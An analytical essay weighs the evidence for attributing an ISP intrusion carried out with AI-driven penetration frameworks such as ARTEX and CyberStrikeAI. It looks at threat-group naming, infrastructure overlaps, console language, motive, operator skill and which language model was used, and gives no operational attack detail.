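Microsoft names groups after weather. The second word of a full name gives the group's origin or motive. "Typhoon" means China, "Sleet" means North Korea and "Tempest" means the group is after money. "Storm" followed by four digits is a temporary label for activity that Microsoft can tell apart from other activity but has not fully identified. Microsoft may later give the group a full name or merge it with one it already knows.

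A Storm number therefore doesn't show whether a group works for a government. Microsoft's list of ARTEX users includes two groups with Storm numbers, one described as a nation-state actor and the other as financially motivated. Microsoft could have given the ISP's attackers a number without knowing who they were. The published accounts don't include one, perhaps because Microsoft had not found enough related activity to define a group, or because it kept the number private.

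The nation-state actor is Storm-0940, the subject of Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The group stole credentials from a backup service run by ConnectWise, a maker of software for managing companies' computers, and used them to enter ConnectWise customers' Microsoft 365 accounts.

*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft made the connection by matching internet addresses ConnectWise had published from the attack with addresses in Microsoft's own investigations of Storm-0940. One match might be a coincidence, because attackers can share addresses or route traffic through other people's machines, but several matches from the same few weeks would be much harder to explain that way.

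The matching addresses connected a new attack to a group that, according to Microsoft, had been active since 2021. They did not by themselves show that the attackers were Chinese. Microsoft had already formed a view of the group's origin, and Greig does not report what that view was based on.

The security company Wiz also found ARTEX activity that overlapped with Storm-0940. IntelFusions reports that Wiz compared infrastructure, tools and attack patterns. In the cases Wiz studied, the agent downloaded a web application's code and configuration files within minutes of first contact and looked for ways around the login. Any ARTEX installation might do the same, so the shared infrastructure is probably the strongest evidence of the overlap.

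On 6 November, Microsoft described Storm-3358 as financially motivated and identified the sector it was attacking and the month in which it began. The accounts of the ISP case include no motive or date, and one victim is not enough to show that the operators prefer a particular sector.

Attacking financial organisations is not enough to show that a group wants money. Storm-0940 also broke into some, according to Greig, and governments have reasons to read banks' records. A ransom demand or stolen funds would be better evidence.

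Some press accounts also claim more about Storm-3358 than Microsoft does. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) lists it among groups linked to China, although Microsoft's summary describes it only as financially motivated.

To make a similar identification in the ISP case, Microsoft would need to find something from the intrusion in its records of an earlier one. The two published addresses are obvious things to search for, and Microsoft has presumably done so. Neither is among the roughly 100 addresses that the FBI published on 5 December from recent AI-enabled attacks. The same operator could still be behind one of those attacks, because attackers change servers often and the FBI compiled its list from its own investigations and reports made to it. If the ISP is outside the United States, the FBI may never have received its records.

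### Country and language

The published accounts do not give the attackers' country. The developers of both platforms are reportedly Chinese, but that is no evidence about this operator, since all ARTEX users have the same developer's program. Similarly, attackers in many countries use Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing program that an American wrote.

The known users of these two platforms show the same thing. The FortiGate attacker who had CyberStrikeAI spoke Russian, and two of the six groups that Microsoft lists as ARTEX users, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, are North Korean.

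The best argument for treating the tools as a clue is that Chinese speakers may have discovered them first and found them easier to use. If most users were Chinese speakers, an unknown user would probably be one too. But this argument depends on who uses the program, which has to be measured separately from who wrote it.

The closest available measurement is the language of the ARTEX consoles. Of those with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. The Hacker News points out that this is the language of the build, which may differ from the operator's. Someone who reads no Chinese can install the Chinese version and translate the page in a browser. Many of the consoles also belong to testers and researchers, whose languages may differ from those of attackers.

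The press accounts don't report the interface language of either console at the ISP attackers' address, or any comments in the attackers' code. People all over the world choose English names for programs and domains, so "Hounded" and "internet-money" are weak evidence of what language the attackers speak. Comments would also be weaker evidence than they used to be, because a language model can write them in whatever language its user requests.

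### Motive

ThreatRoundup describes the objective in the ISP case and the seven similar intrusions as "data and access". This identifies what the attackers were trying to obtain, but not why they wanted it. A fraudster could use subscriber records to impersonate customers, and an extortionist could threaten to publish the records. An intelligence service could use the connection locations to find out where a particular person lives.

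The domain name suggests an interest in money, but it could be a joke, or the attackers could have bought it from someone else. The press accounts don't mention a ransom demand, but defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours, possibly before an extortionist would have made one. Up to that point, a spy and a ransomware gang could have left the same records.

The search for gift cards in one of the other seven intrusions looks more clearly criminal. It is evidence about the ISP's attackers only if they also carried out that intrusion, which Microsoft could not establish.

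### Number of people and skill

Press accounts refer to both "the operator" and "the attackers", but these terms don't establish how many people were involved. Security companies often use "threat actor" for a group whose size they don't know. The amount of activity is also a poor guide to the number of people, because AI agents can now do much of the work. Bot Mutiny reports that a single ARTEX controller attacked organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered from that controller might show whether one person or several gave the instructions, but the published evidence in the ISP case includes no such transcripts.

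The operators' skill has become hard to judge for the same reason. A few years ago, the code repairs and the relay at the ISP would have pointed to an experienced intruder. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. A beginner using CyberStrikeAI might have produced the same commands.

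An expert might also have used CyberStrikeAI. BushidoToken (2026) argues in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* that the most capable ransomware crews mostly avoid AI attack frameworks, which they consider noisy and unpredictable, and that smaller groups are doing most of the experimenting. But the article also cites a case in which someone working with INC and Lynx, two established ransomware operations, used CyberStrikeAI against FortiGate devices. The general tendency of skilled crews to avoid such tools therefore doesn't establish how skilled the ISP's attackers were.

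The modifications to ARTEX would be a sign of programming ability only if the attackers had made substantial changes themselves. They could instead have downloaded Hounded from its author or asked a language model to make the changes.

### The AI model

The language model used by the CyberStrikeAI console is also unknown. A console using Claude may look the same from outside the server as one using DeepSeek.

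The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family. This is the best published evidence on which models attackers choose. ARTEX also works with Claude, GPT, Grok, Kimi and others, so the attackers had alternatives.

This makes it reasonable to guess that Hounded used a DeepSeek model, although the FBI does not give percentages and Hounded's author may have changed the default settings. The guess doesn't apply to the intrusion, because the server was running CyberStrikeAI when the ISP's machines contacted it. The FBI studied users of a different platform, and the ISP's attackers may have changed models when they changed platforms.

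A CyberStrikeAI user may use more than one model. According to BushidoToken, the attacker who worked with INC and Lynx spent about $4,500 through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models from one account. An OpenRouter customer could use a cheap model for scanning and a better one for repairing code. Identifying the models the ISP's attackers used would probably require the settings on their server or records from the company that supplied the models.

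Even confirmed use of a DeepSeek model would be poor evidence of the operators' nationality. People in most countries can pay for DeepSeek's service, and anyone with suitable hardware can download several of its models and run them privately. An attacker in Brazil might choose DeepSeek just because it is capable and fairly cheap.
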